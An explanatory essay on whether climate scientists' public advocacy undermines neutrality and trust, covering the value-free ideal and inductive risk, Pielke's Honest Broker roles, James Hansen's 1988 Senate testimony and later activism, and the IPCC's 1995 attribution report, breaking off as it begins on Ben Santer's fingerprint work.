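# Climate scientists' public advocacy, scientific neutrality and public trust, with a comparison to AI researchers

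## What scientific neutrality means and what counts as advocacy

Since the late 1980s, some climate scientists have both studied climate change and told governments and the public what to do about it. They have testified to legislatures, written newspaper articles and signed petitions, and a few have gone to jail for blocking roads or buildings. Some of their colleagues think this advocacy reduces public trust in the whole field. Scientists who argue publicly against climate policy have faced the same complaint from its supporters. More recently, artificial intelligence researchers who warn that their technology could cause human extinction have faced a similar complaint.

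Audiences give a scientist's warning more weight than a lobbyist's because they think the scientist has no side. A scientist who urges a course of action may seem to have taken a side, and may lose the reason people were listening. According to Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, those who counsel restraint worry mainly that activism will damage a reputation for impartiality, and that this long-term loss will outweigh whatever the activism gained. According to *What is the role of scientists in meeting the environmental challenges* (2024), confusing the scientist's role with the advocate's could undermine public trust, but science might lose as much credibility if scientists held back from advocacy about threats they judged extreme.

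People who argue about scientific neutrality often talk past each other because "neutral" can describe at least three things. Research is neutral when a scientist's politics don't affect how they read the data. Conduct is neutral when a scientist reports findings in public but doesn't comment on policy. A scientist has a reputation for neutrality when an audience believes they are impartial, whether or not they are. An oceanographer can do careful work on sea level and also campaign for a carbon tax. A colleague who never comments on policy might still discard inconvenient measurements for political reasons. A scientist who does honest work and stays out of politics may find that much of the public still thinks climate science is fraudulent. So a survey showing that the public still trusts outspoken scientists is not evidence that their research is unbiased. Nor does finding bias in a paper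 give any reason to think its author should have stayed out of a policy debate.

### The value-free ideal and the risk of error

Philosophers have mostly debated neutrality in research. The value-free ideal is the view that scientists should judge whether a claim is supported without relying on moral or political values. Douglas (2000) points out in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that nearly everyone accepts that values may help decide which problems to study, what experimenters may do to human subjects and how society uses the results. The dispute is about the role of values in the rest of the research process, including judging whether a claim is supported.

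One political argument for the value-free ideal comes from the philosopher Gregor Betz, quoted in Klimazwiebel (2013), a blog on climate science and society. Betz derives the ideal from democratic principles and personal autonomy. Roughly, if scientists' politics influence what counts as a fact, they also influence voters who never agreed to those politics. Bright, in *Du Bois' democratic defence of the value free ideal*, finds a related argument in the work of the American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who held that scientists must uphold the ideal to keep the public's trust.

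The best-known objection goes back to the philosopher Richard Rudner, who argued in 1953 that scientists cannot do their job without making value judgements. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We want more evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Carl Hempel later called the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk".

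Douglas extended the point from the final verdict to the work that leads up to it. Her example is dioxin, an industrial pollutant. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats dosed with dioxin, and regulators came to rely heavily on it. Pathologists re-examined the same slides of rat liver for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and at the paper industry's request in 1990, and got different tumour counts each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 could not agree on every classification and resorted to majority votes. Calling every borderline lesion harmless will miss some cancers and may lead regulators to allow too much dioxin, while calling them all malignant may impose costs on industry that protect nobody. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would normally help, but at the higher doses other damage to the liver revealed it.

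Douglas agrees with Hempel that a value judgement is never evidence for a hypothesis, so a scientist may not conclude that a tumour is present because finding one would be convenient. In her view, values bear only on how much evidence to require, given the consequences of each kind of mistake.

### How sure is sure enough

The reasoning fits in one line of algebra. Suppose a scientist thinks that a danger is real with probability *p* and must either assert it or stay silent. A false alarm costs *F*. A missed danger costs *M*. Correct calls cost nothing. The expected cost of speaking is then (1 − *p*) × *F*, and the expected cost of silence is *p* × *M*. Speaking is the better bet when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

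*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold for warning is 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. A scientist who would speak only at 99%, the confidence level James Hansen gave the US Senate in 1988, is treating a false alarm as 99 times as bad as a miss. Few people who insist on near-certainty before warning anyone would defend that ratio if they saw it.

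*Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* (Lloyd, Oreskes and colleagues, 2021) argues that climate scientists demand stronger proof than civil courts do. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, reserves the words "very likely" for probabilities of at least 90%. A civil court in the United States or Britain generally requires only that a claim be more likely than not. The paper cites a 2019 study of tropical cyclones, led by the climate scientist Thomas Knutson, that applied both kinds of standard. Under the usual 95% standard, its eleven authors had low confidence that human influence had changed the storms' intensity in any ocean basin. When they judged by the balance of evidence instead, ten concluded that the strongest storms had become detectably more intense worldwide since the early 1980s, and eight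 concluded that human influence had contributed.

A 95% standard in a statistical test limits how often the test will find an effect where there is none. It is not a 95% probability that the claim is true, so we cannot read a scientist's *F* and *M* directly off a significance level. Lloyd and colleagues argue that the right standard depends on who will use the answer and for what. They do not claim that misses are worse than false alarms.

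The formula is silent about who pays. The public bears most of the cost of a missed danger, whereas a good part of the cost of a false alarm falls on the scientist who raised it, and perhaps on colleagues whom people will believe less next time. A scientist who minds about reputation may thus wait for more evidence than the public would want. (Whether that is a fault depends on how much future warnings are worth.)

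The formula also allows only two choices, and a scientist usually has others, such as collecting more data, if there is time, or reporting the probability and leaving the decision to somebody else. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed reporting the probability in a 1956 reply to Rudner, and it is a good reply. If a scientist says "70%", a coastal city and an insurance company can each use that number to weigh the consequences of being wrong for themselves. Ernan McMullin, another philosopher, similarly held that the people who apply the science should weigh such consequences.

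Rudner anticipated this, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 70% accepts the claim that the probability is 70%, which could also be wrong. Betz answers that scientists need not give a precise number and can instead weaken a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt. *To hedge or not to hedge* describes several of the methods Betz lists, such as adding qualifications, making a claim conditional on a stated assumption, or presenting more than one reading of ambiguous data. Betz's model is the IPCC, which tells authors who cannot agree on a range of values to try to give an order of magnitude instead.

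This defence works fairly well for the headline claim in a long assessment. Knutson and colleagues, for example, published their conclusions under both standards and let readers choose. It works less well for routine judgments that never reach a minister, such as a pathologist's hundredth borderline slide. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics who faulted Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they have to report. An IPCC author who feels about 90% sure must still choose between "likely" and "very likely", and may well consider which mistake would do more harm.

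The critics' view also has a problem. If scientists set their standards by their values, those with different values will reach different results from the same evidence. *Values Bias and Replicability* connects this to the replicability crisis, the discovery that many published findings do not hold up when other researchers repeat the work. The ideal of neutrality may be worth aiming for even if nobody fully achieves it.

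Resolving the disagreement between Rudner and Betz would not settle whether climate scientists should recommend policies. Rudner's claim that scientists must judge how much evidence is enough does not imply that they should campaign for a carbon tax. Someone who agrees with Betz can still think that a scientist who reports carefully hedged findings is free, as a citizen, to join a political party.

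### Roles in public

The usual vocabulary for describing scientists' conduct in public comes from *The Honest Broker* (2007) by Roger Pielke Jr, then at the University of Colorado. A review in American Scientist explains that Pielke builds his scheme from a two-by-two grid, with views of democracy on one axis and views of science on the other. One view of democracy, which he names after James Madison, is that experts are one more interest competing with the rest. The other, named after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, is that experts help by clarifying the choices for those who decide. The two views of science are that it supplies facts from outside politics, or that it is mixed up with politics from the start.

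| | Science stands outside politics | Science is part of the political process |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts as one interest among many** | Pure scientist | Issue advocate |
| **Experts clarify the choices** | Science arbiter | Honest broker |

The pure scientist does research and leaves others to find a use for it. The science arbiter answers decision-makers' factual questions, such as how far the sea would rise after two degrees of warming. The issue advocate tries to narrow the options, often to one. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* gives Hansen's insistence on nuclear energy as an example. The honest broker seeks to "expand (or at least clarify) the scope of choice", in Pielke's words, quoted in Adler's *Devaluing Science* (2007). A broker on climate would lay out taxes, regulation, nuclear power, sea walls and doing nothing, with the likely consequences of each.

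Pielke (2007), in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, says advocates have "a noble role in any democracy". He objects to stealth advocacy, in which someone promotes a policy while claiming only to report the science. A typical example is "The science tells us we must halve emissions by 2030". An emissions target depends on how much risk people will accept and what they will give up to avoid it, which no measurement can determine. According to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* in Issues in Science and Technology, Pielke has accused the IPCC itself of stealth advocacy.

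Simon Donner, a climate scientist at the University of British Columbia, doubts that anyone can really be an honest broker. In *Finding the balance between science and values in public engagement* (2014), a post on his blog Maribo, he recalls telling Pielke that Pielke's newspaper article about hurricanes was misleading. Pielke readily admitted that the 700-word article left out most of hurricane preparation. Donner's point is that any summary requires choosing what to include, so readers who would have chosen differently may think the writer is partisan, even if the writer believes he is acting as a broker. Pielke partly agrees. In *SERIES*, an online introduction to the scheme, he says that brokering is really difficult for any one person and that committees do it best. That is sensible, but it leaves scientists who speak publicly on their own to choose among the other roles.

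The setting matters too. Pielke contrasts an approaching tornado with national abortion policy. Everyone in a tornado's path wants to live, so the forecast nearly settles what to do, but no amount of facts will settle abortion policy. Much of the dispute over climate advocacy is about which of these cases climate change resembles.

In *The IPCC and finding the balance between science and advocacy*, Donner places statements on a continuum from science to advocacy. As scientists move towards advocacy, their personal worldview influences their judgements more, the judgements become less certain, and the professional risk increases. A scientist might begin by reporting that the sea has risen, then describe the dangers, compare possible policies, call for action in general terms and finally demand limits on coal plants. Donner considers a position on the continuum wrong only if other people have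 assigned it or the scientist has chosen it without thinking.

This seems closer to how scientists talk than four separate roles do, but it assumes that risk rises with advocacy, which need not be true. Telling a room of environmentalists to cut emissions is advocacy, but it probably carries very little risk. Schmidt and Donner (2017), in *Scientific advocacy*, allow for this by linking the risk to whether the audience shares the values behind the position.

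### Advocacy, activism and credibility

John Kotcher, who studies climate communication at George Mason University, said in Sigma Xi's *For Scientists, Public Engagement Means Finding Their Advocacy Comfort Zone* (2017) that scientists lack common definitions of advocacy. *Advocacy, activism, and lobbying*, a study of academics in public health, found the same lack of agreement in that field and notes that even British and American dictionaries differ in their definitions.

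Advocacy is publicly supporting a course of action to persuade others, usually through conventional channels such as articles, letters and testimony. The term applies to any political position, so a scientist who urges a legislature to reject a carbon limit is as much an advocate as one who urges it to pass one. Activism is direct public action for political change, such as marches, campaigns and sit-ins. Thürmer and colleagues distinguish the two in much the same way, and add that people associate activism more strongly with partisanship. *The biospheric emergency calls for scientists to change tactics* treats activism as an especially direct kind of advocacy, so some studies of "advocacy" may include protest. Civil disobedience is protest that deliberately, publicly and non-violently breaks the law.

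Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, define advocacy as a plea meant to persuade others to believe and act similarly, and distinguish it from relaying research to the public. A warning without a recommendation is hard to classify, because a scientist who says only that a danger is grave generally still hopes that somebody will act. Some of the climate scientists interviewed for the study thought that silence, too, could look like taking sides.

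Credibility is how far an audience believes a scientist. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how competent, honest and well-meaning the scientist seems. Messling and colleagues stress that credibility with the public and credibility with other scientists are separate concerns. Members of the public cannot check a climate model, so they judge the scientist by other signs. Other scientists can check the model, and they also review papers and decide who gets grants. A scientist can therefore keep the respect of one audience while losing that of the other. A scientist's employer can also matter, and Garrard et al. (2016), in *Beyond advocacy*, observe that academics and scientists at campaigning organisations may be freer to speak out than those who work for a government.

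## James Hansen's Senate testimony of 1988

On 23 June 1988 James Hansen, a physicist who ran NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies in New York, told the US Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that global warming had begun. Senator Timothy Wirth of Colorado had arranged the hearing and presided over most of it. Much of the country was in drought and Washington was sweltering. Hansen had shown the committee some of the same maps the previous November and attracted little attention, but this time The New York Times reported his testimony on its front page.

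### What Hansen told the senators

Hansen (1988), in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, opened with three conclusions. The Earth was warmer in 1988 than at any time since instrumental records began about a century earlier. The warming was large enough to attribute to the greenhouse effect with "a high degree of confidence". In his group's computer simulations, the greenhouse effect was already strong enough to change the odds of extreme events such as summer heat waves.

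He illustrated the last point with hot summers in Washington. A summer counted as "hot" if it was as warm as the hottest third of summers between 1950 and 1980, so the chance of one in that period was 33%. In the simulations, the chance was 55% to 70% in the 1990s, and Hansen suggested 40% to 60% for the late 1980s. He also said that nobody could blame a specific drought on the greenhouse effect.

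Hansen's statement ended with a request for better climate models and more global observations, and didn't propose cutting emissions. Other witnesses went further. According to the Associated Press (2018), which republished its original report for the thirtieth anniversary, the ecologist George Woodwell said that a cut of about 3 billion tons a year in carbon emissions was "well within reach". William Moomaw, a chemist at a policy research group, recommended using fossil fuels more efficiently. The Times reported in its headline that an expert had told the Senate global warming had begun, and in the line below mentioned a call for sharp cuts in burning fossil fuels. A hurried reader would probably have attributed both the warning and the call for cuts to Hansen.

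### How he arrived at 99%

Hansen's most famous number came from a short calculation. He took the average global temperature from 1950 to 1980 as the baseline. By 1987 the temperature was almost 0.4°C above it, and early 1988 was warmer still. He then needed to know how much the temperature normally varies from year to year. Hansen (2021), in *1988*, a draft chapter of a memoir, gives the standard deviation, a measure of the typical variation around an average, as 0.13°C. Dividing the warming by the variation gives:

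0.4 / 0.13 ≈ 3.1

If yearly temperatures follow a bell curve around a stable average, about 0.3% of years fall more than three standard deviations from that average. Hansen rounded up and told the senators that the probability of such a warming by chance was about 1%. He therefore had "99 percent confidence" that this was "a real warming trend".

Rounding up was wise, because the bell curve makes the calculation look more precise than it is. The 0.13°C describes how single years scatter around a thirty-year average. Slow changes in the oceans can also warm or cool the planet for decades, and thirty years of data are little guide to how large those swings can be. If they are large, a departure of 0.4°C is less remarkable than it looks. The last step is also imprecise, because a 1% chance of seeing this much warming in a stable climate is not the same as a 1% chance that the climate is stable.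 In a footnote to the memoir, Hansen explains that he meant the phrase as a lay person would understand it, and warns that formal definitions of confidence can also hide arbitrary assumptions.

Even a perfect version of this calculation would show only that the warming was real, not what caused it, since a brighter sun or a lull in volcanic eruptions can also warm the planet. Hansen argued separately that greenhouse gases were the cause, a step called attribution. The warming was about as large as his models predicted from the growth of greenhouse gases. The upper atmosphere seemed to be cooling while the surface warmed, which greenhouse gases should cause and a brighter sun should not. The data also suggested more warming over land than over the open ocean, and more in winter than in summer. Hansen told the senators that in all these details the signal was "at best just beginning to emerge",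 and he gave no percentage for his confidence about the cause.

The distinction affects how likely Hansen was to be wrong. If "a high degree of confidence" meant 90%, the probability that the warming was real and that greenhouse gases had caused it would be 0.99 × 0.90, or about 89%. His chance of being wrong would then be about one in nine, instead of one in a hundred.

### What the newspapers printed

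The Times reported that Hansen was 99% certain the warming was not natural and that a buildup of carbon dioxide and other artificial gases had caused it. The Associated Press reported a 1% chance that he was wrong to blame man-made gases. Both reports applied his 99% figure to his second claim, about the cause, instead of his first.

Scientists and universities made the same mistake. In *Global Warming*, Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado who defended Hansen before a House subcommittee in May 1989, also attached the 99% to the buildup of greenhouse gases. Columbia Magazine's *Hansen to Congress* (2008) went further and described him as 99% certain that pollution was causing droughts and heat waves.

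Hansen shares the blame for this confusion with careless reporters. In his memoir, he describes the Times article as an accurate account of the message he meant to convey. In the testimony, he used the 1% figure to argue that the match with the predicted greenhouse warming was significant, so a listener could easily have confused the two claims. His later summaries also vary. In a debate ten years later, he recalled having said that the warming was "probably due at least in part" to human-made gases. By 2008, his version was that they were "almost surely" responsible.

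A different mistake caused more trouble at the time. Hansen recalls that most news stories said he had blamed the greenhouse effect for the drought, although the Associated Press reported in its first sentence that he had said the opposite. To correct this, he went on a Sunday television programme, planning to use two large dice. One represented the climate of 1951 to 1980, with two red sides for hot summers, two white for average ones and two blue for cool ones. The other represented the end of the century and had four red sides, giving a 67% chance of a hot summer, near the top of the range he had given for Washington.

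Later in 1988, Kevin Trenberth and colleagues, also at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, calculated that unusually cool water in the tropical Pacific might have contributed to the drought by pushing storms away from the United States. The press ran headlines saying the greenhouse effect had not caused the drought. Schneider called this an "artificial debate", because Hansen had never blamed the drought on the greenhouse effect, and Trenberth's group agreed with Hansen that warming could make such droughts more likely.

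### Objections from other climate scientists

Hansen told the senators that his model tended to produce extra heat in the Midwest and Southeast, apparently because the Atlantic off the East Coast warmed more slowly than the land and altered the winds. Jerome Namias, a leading weather forecaster, was furious and insisted that the 1988 drought had no connection with the greenhouse effect. Hansen concedes that Namias was partly right. The model could not simulate changes in ocean currents and was too coarse for such a regional forecast. Later models that simulated ocean currents showed that stretch of the Atlantic warming more than average.

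The geochemist Wallace Broecker called from a meeting of the National Academy of Sciences, where Namias was complaining, and offered to read out a clarification if Hansen would write one. Hansen refused. He disagreed with Namias about the drought and thought no statement would satisfy him. He also feared that attention to even a minor flaw would get into the news and "perhaps spoil any good produced by the testimony". This fear is the most troubling detail in his account, because a scientist who holds back a correction over its political effect has let the cause influence what he tells his colleagues, even if the error was small and the main conclusions were sound.

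Other critics questioned the temperature record. Cities had grown up around many thermometers, and cities are warmer than the countryside. Patrick Michaels, a climatologist at the University of Virginia, argued in The Washington Post in January 1989 that after correcting for this there might have been little or no global warming. He asked whether it was irresponsible to point this out in public, much the same question people were asking about Hansen. Tom Karl, a government expert on temperature records, and Phil Jones of the University of East Anglia did find that Hansen's group had overstated warming in the United States by about 0.3°C. But Schneider calculated that even if the global record had the same error, about 0.5°C of warming over the century would remain.

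Many climatologists accepted the warming but thought Hansen had gone too far. On the morning of the hearing, at a meeting at NASA headquarters, a senior NASA scientist remarked that "no respectable scientist" would claim to have detected human-made warming. Hansen replied that he knew a scientist who was about to do so. In May 1989 researchers met for a week in Amherst, Massachusetts, largely to discuss his claims. Richard Kerr covered the meeting for the journal Science in an article headlined "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat", which Hansen quotes in his memoir. One scientist told Kerr that most of those attending would say in a secret ballot that greenhouse warming had probably arrived. Another was bothered by "a scientist telling Congress things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". Kerr concluded that the researchers did not think Hansen was demonstrably wrong and mainly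 objected to his leaving out caveats.

Hansen gave his best-known answer to this kind of caution before most of the criticism appeared. After the hearing, he gave the Times reporter a line saying that it was time "to stop waffling so much" and to admit that the evidence was "pretty strong". He had written it for the press that day but forgotten to use it during the discussion. He later argued that colleagues punish scientists for false alarms when reviewing their papers and grant proposals, while nobody punishes them for "fiddling while Rome burns". Philosophers discuss these unequal consequences of error as inductive risk.

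Hansen was probably right about the incentives, but his critics may still have read the evidence correctly. Schneider, for one, was not timid. He told the House subcommittee that he favoured acting early, as insurance against catastrophe, and called this a personal value judgement. But he also thought it would take another decade or two to be sure that the greenhouse signal had emerged. Someone could want prompt action on climate and still think that Hansen had announced the result too soon.

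Thirty years later Gavin Schmidt, who had succeeded Hansen at the Goddard Institute, concluded that Hansen had been right. RealClimate's *30 years after Hansen's testimony* (2018) compares the temperature record with simulations that include only natural influences. By 1988 the real temperature was well outside the natural range, and would have been even if natural variability were twice as large as the model estimates. Schmidt admits that Hansen was "going out on a little bit of a limb", because scientists had poorer estimates of natural variability in 1988, so Hansen may have spoken too confidently for the evidence then available even though he turned out to be right.

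### Did Senator Wirth heat the room?

In 2007 Wirth told the PBS programme Frontline that "we" had opened all the windows the night before the hearing so that the air conditioning would not work. The story is one of the most repeated about the hearing, but Wirth withdrew it as untrue in a 2015 Washington Post article. David Lipsky gathers the accounts in the source notes to his book *The Parrot and the Igloo* and prefers Wirth's first version. He suspects that Wirth took it back because opponents of climate policy had begun using it as evidence of manipulation. Lipsky may be right about the motive, but the story depends heavily on Wirth's retracted account, and the accounts of opened windows that Lipsky cites all date from 2007 or later, about two decades after the hearing.

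The evidence that the organisers wanted hot weather is much better. Hansen had told Wirth's staff that the November hearing would have worked better in summer. David Harwood, one of Wirth's aides, told the environmental magazine Grist (2008) that they had agreed to work out when Washington would be really hot. The reason for choosing 23 June is less certain. Schneider wrote in a 1989 book that Wirth chose it because it was the anniversary of the hottest day ever recorded in the city, but the Post reported in 2015 that a bill's timetable had determined the date.

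Hansen helped to stage the event, though there is no sign that he had anything to do with the windows. He argued for a summer hearing, and the day before it he telephoned the environmental campaigner Rafe Pomerance to make sure that reporters would come, because he was going to make "a pretty strong statement".

### How the forecasts turned out

Hansen also showed the senators how the climate might change under three scenarios for greenhouse gases. Schmidt compared his projections with what happened between 1984 and 2017.

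| Scenario | Assumption | Predicted warming per decade | Heating from human causes, compared with later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Business as usual | 0.33°C | Almost twice as high |
| B | Intermediate growth | 0.28°C | 20–30% too high |
| C | Drastic cuts, with no net growth in the gases after 2000 | 0.16°C | About 40% too low |
| **Observed** | | **0.19–0.21°C** | |

Actual warming fell between Hansen's scenarios B and C. On the raw numbers, scenario B warmed a third to a half too fast, and scenario A was further off. *Hausfather Climate Model Paper Not What It's Cracked up to Be*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that Hansen's model substantially over-forecast warming and points out that Hansen himself called scenario A "business as usual".

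A climate forecast can fail because the model is wrong or because people emit different amounts of gas from what the forecaster assumed. To separate these causes, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections*, compared how much warming each model produced for a given amount of heating with how much actually occurred. They concluded that models published between 1970 and 2007 had predicted global warming skilfully. Schmidt did a simpler calculation for scenario B. With the heating that actually occurred, its predicted warming would be 20% to 30% lower, at 0.20°C to 0.22°C per decade, which is very close to the observations. The correction works less well for scenario C because the heating in it did not rise steadily (RealClimate, 2019).

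Schmidt also co-wrote the 2019 evaluation, so these checks on his own institute's old forecast are not wholly independent. Still, he acknowledges that a model somewhat less sensitive to carbon dioxide than Hansen's would probably have matched the observations better. The excess heating in scenario B was almost equal to the amount by which it overestimated heating from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial gases that trap heat and damage the ozone layer. Hansen's team had designed the scenarios in 1983, before governments agreed to restrict CFCs. That agreement was nine months old when Hansen testified, so "business as usual" was already a misleading name for scenario A. Opponents have used the scenarios selectively too. According to RealClimate, when Michaels told Congress in 1998 that the forecast had been wrong by 300%, he showed a graph from which he had erased scenarios B and C.

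### What changed after the hearing

In 1981, 38% of Americans told pollsters they had heard or read about the greenhouse effect. The figure was 68% in surveys from the months after the hearing, according to Grist, and 79% in a 1989 poll, according to the historian Spencer Weart, whom Lipsky quotes. Members of Congress had introduced 32 climate bills by the end of 1988, but none became law. George H. W. Bush, then running for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect".

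The polls don't allow a good estimate of how much of this was Hansen's doing. They leave a gap of about seven years before the hearing, during which Time put global warming on its cover and the ozone hole was in the news. The drought then led many people to wonder about the climate, whether or not they had heard of Hansen. Allan Mazur and Jinling Lee, whom Lipsky also quotes, studied the news coverage and called the timing of the testimony "critical". Reporters had come to the hearing expecting a story about the drought.

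The November hearing is the nearest thing to a control. The committee was the same and the scientific material was similar, but the weather was miserable and the press paid little attention. The comparison is imperfect, since Hansen spoke more boldly in June, but it suggests that the testimony needed the heat wave to have the effect it did. The polls measured only whether people had heard of the greenhouse effect, so they do not show whether Hansen's boldness raised or lowered public trust in climate scientists.

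### From findings to policy

Senator Al Gore invited Hansen to testify again in May 1989. As a government employee, Hansen had to submit his written testimony for review, and the White House Office of Management and Budget changed it. According to Hansen (2024), in *Dry Gets Drier, Wet Gets Wetter, Storms Get Stronger*, a later chapter of the memoir, officials added a paragraph, written in the first person as if by him, warning that his projected changes in drought and storms were not "reliable predictions". They also added a sentence saying that nobody knew how much of the growth in greenhouse gases was natural. When he objected, they agreed only to exempt CFCs, which have no natural source.

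Hansen faxed Senator Gore to suggest that he ask about the first insertion. The Times ran the story on its front page before the hearing began. The White House replied that it had wanted to avoid the appearance of disagreement within the administration, according to a 1995 account quoted in All Our Yesterdays' *May 8 1989 Bush administration exposed gagging climate scientist James Hansen* (2026).

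In *Climate Surprises*, Hansen (1989) told the hearing that he didn't mind officials reviewing statements about policy, but that they should not alter the science. When Gore accused the administration of being scared of the truth, Hansen interrupted to say that "we have to be careful to distinguish between truth and opinion". His own draft had not kept entirely to the science, however. In it he claimed that many policies would slow the growth of carbon dioxide and also make good economic sense. The budget office had rewritten that sentence too, which was allowed under the rule he gave Gore.

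Within days the White House announced a meeting on global warming and came out in favour of a treaty. Hansen gives Gore much of the credit. Hansen had decided to go back to research and leave interviews to Schneider and Michael Oppenheimer, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund.

Hansen was still keeping his distance from politics in 1998, when he debated Michaels on whether there was enough scientific evidence to prove that we should limit emissions. *A public debate on the science of global warming* (Hansen and Michaels, 2000) records that Hansen took the affirmative side, promised to treat the question as a scientific one, and declined to get into "political discussion". He then argued that large climate change would probably do more harm than good and that it made sense to begin limiting it. Whether we *should* limit emissions also depends on the cost and who would pay. Hansen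 therefore came close to what Roger Pielke Jr calls stealth advocacy, though most of the audience must have known which side he was on.

By the mid-2000s Hansen had given up this reserve. In a lecture in December 2005 he called for prompt emissions cuts. The next month he told The New York Times that NASA headquarters had ordered its press staff to review his lectures, papers, web postings and interview requests. A NASA spokesman denied trying to silence him and said scientists were free to discuss findings but should leave policy statements to policymakers. Hansen had accepted almost the same rule in 1989. But the review also covered his scientific papers, and in 2008 NASA's inspector general concluded that the headquarters press office had played down or misrepresented climate research between 2004 and early 2006. Literary Hub's *How the Bush Administration Hid the Dangers Posed by Climate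 Change* describes political appointees across the climate agencies rewording scientists' firm conclusions as tentative ones.

On the twentieth anniversary of his testimony, Hansen (2008) gave a House committee a detailed programme. The government would tax coal, oil and gas at the first sale or the port of entry and return all the money to the public, with an equal share for each adult and half a share for each child. Hansen expected people on low and middle incomes to gain financially by using less carbon. He also wanted a moratorium on new coal-fired power plants and said that, in his opinion, the heads of fossil fuel companies should stand trial for "high crimes against humanity and nature". He called the tax "essential" without labelling that claim as opinion.

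A year later police in West Virginia arrested him at a protest against mountaintop coal mining. Police arrested him again outside the White House in 2011 and 2013, at protests against the Keystone XL oil pipeline. He retired from NASA in 2013 to spend more time on political and legal efforts to limit emissions.

If advocacy means publicly supporting a course of action, Hansen's prepared statement of June 1988 hardly qualifies. In it he asked for more research but not for any action on emissions, and "stop waffling" was advice to other scientists about how to describe the evidence. The broader definition that Messling and colleagues use might include the testimony, since Hansen had picked the season and alerted the press because he wanted people to respond. The sentence about policy in 1989 and the debate in 1998 were mild advocacy. The 2005 lecture was advocacy by any definition, and his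 arrests were for civil disobedience. Hansen had not yet recommended any climate policy in public when he gave the testimony that made him famous. It was also what annoyed his colleagues most in 1988 and 1989, because they objected to how sure he sounded.

Other researchers still take Hansen's science seriously despite his later campaigning. In 2025 he and his colleagues argued that warming had accelerated and that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by about 4.5°C, compared with the IPCC's best estimate of 3°C. Zeke Hausfather, who led the 2019 evaluation, placed their estimate at the high end of the published range but did not think anyone could confidently call it wrong.

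Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues (2026) used this high climate sensitivity to forecast a record year in *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year*. Their argument depends on aerosols, tiny airborne particles that mostly cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. If that cooling was still growing between 1970 and 2005, it hid some of the greenhouse warming, and the climate is more sensitive than the thermometer record suggests. Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* shows that a standard set of models from around 2004 tracked the past century's temperatures well. That agreement doesn't rule out Hansen's view, because a model with too little sensitivity and too little aerosol cooling could fit the past equally well.

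Skeptical Science's *Why Hansen may end up being right about 2026* (2026) tests Hansen's forecast with a separate statistical model, which combines the long-term trend, forecasts of El Niño (a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific) and temperatures for the first half of the year. It finds that the odds of a record depend on which of six temperature datasets one uses. Hansen's forecast is for NASA's dataset, and the full-year figure had not appeared by early December 2026.

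## Ben Santer and the 1995 report of the UN climate panel

When Hansen told the Senate that global warming had begun, he chose his own words and spoke only for himself. Scientists who write IPCC reports have much less freedom, because outside experts and governments comment on their drafts. In 1995 they and the delegates of 96 countries agreed on a more cautious version of Hansen's claim, that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". The following summer an industry group and a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences accused the IPCC of rewriting the chapter that supported this sentence for political purposes. They mostly blamed Ben Santer, the chapter's lead author.

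### Neutrality by procedure

The IPCC does no research of its own and, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC*, relies mainly on published, peer-reviewed work. *Peer Review* (2022), by Paul Edwards, a historian of climate science and an author of the IPCC's sixth assessment, describes how the reports are drafted and reviewed. The authors first criticise their own early drafts. Outside experts then review the first complete draft, and almost anyone who claims some expertise can take part. Governments and experts comment on the next draft. The authors must answer every comment and explain any rejections. The sixth assessment required 199,630 answers. Government officials may comment on the main report but not write any of it.

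Governments have more power over the summary for policymakers, the only part most politicians read, than over the chapters. Their delegates meet with the scientists to approve the summary line by line and certify that it is consistent with the chapters. The chapters are too long to approve this way, so governments only "accept" them, certifying that each is comprehensive, objective and balanced without agreeing to every sentence.

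Reports must also be relevant to policy without prescribing it. An author may estimate how a carbon tax would affect emissions but may not recommend one. The IPCC's original task included formulating policy responses, but a separate negotiating body took over that job after the first assessment, according to *Analysing the IPCC as Actors, Activities and Forms of Authority*.

IPCC authors can misuse the rule against being "policy prescriptive". Reviewers of a 2018 report complained that it presented one way of removing carbon dioxide, burning plants for energy and burying the emissions, as workable on a very large scale. Some authors deflected the criticism by citing the rule. Edwards calls the presentation misleading and admits that he sometimes used the same excuse in his own IPCC work.

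### Looking for a fingerprint

Santer, a climate modeller at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, took on chapter 8 of the second assessment after at least two other scientists had turned it down. The chapter covered attribution and the step before it, detection, which means showing that a change in climate is statistically unusual.

It is hard to tell what caused warming from the global average temperature alone, so Santer and others looked at where the temperature had changed. Each cause should leave a different pattern, or "fingerprint". Hansen had mentioned one such clue in 1988, the apparent cooling of the upper atmosphere, which suggested that the warming came from greenhouse gases rather than the sun.

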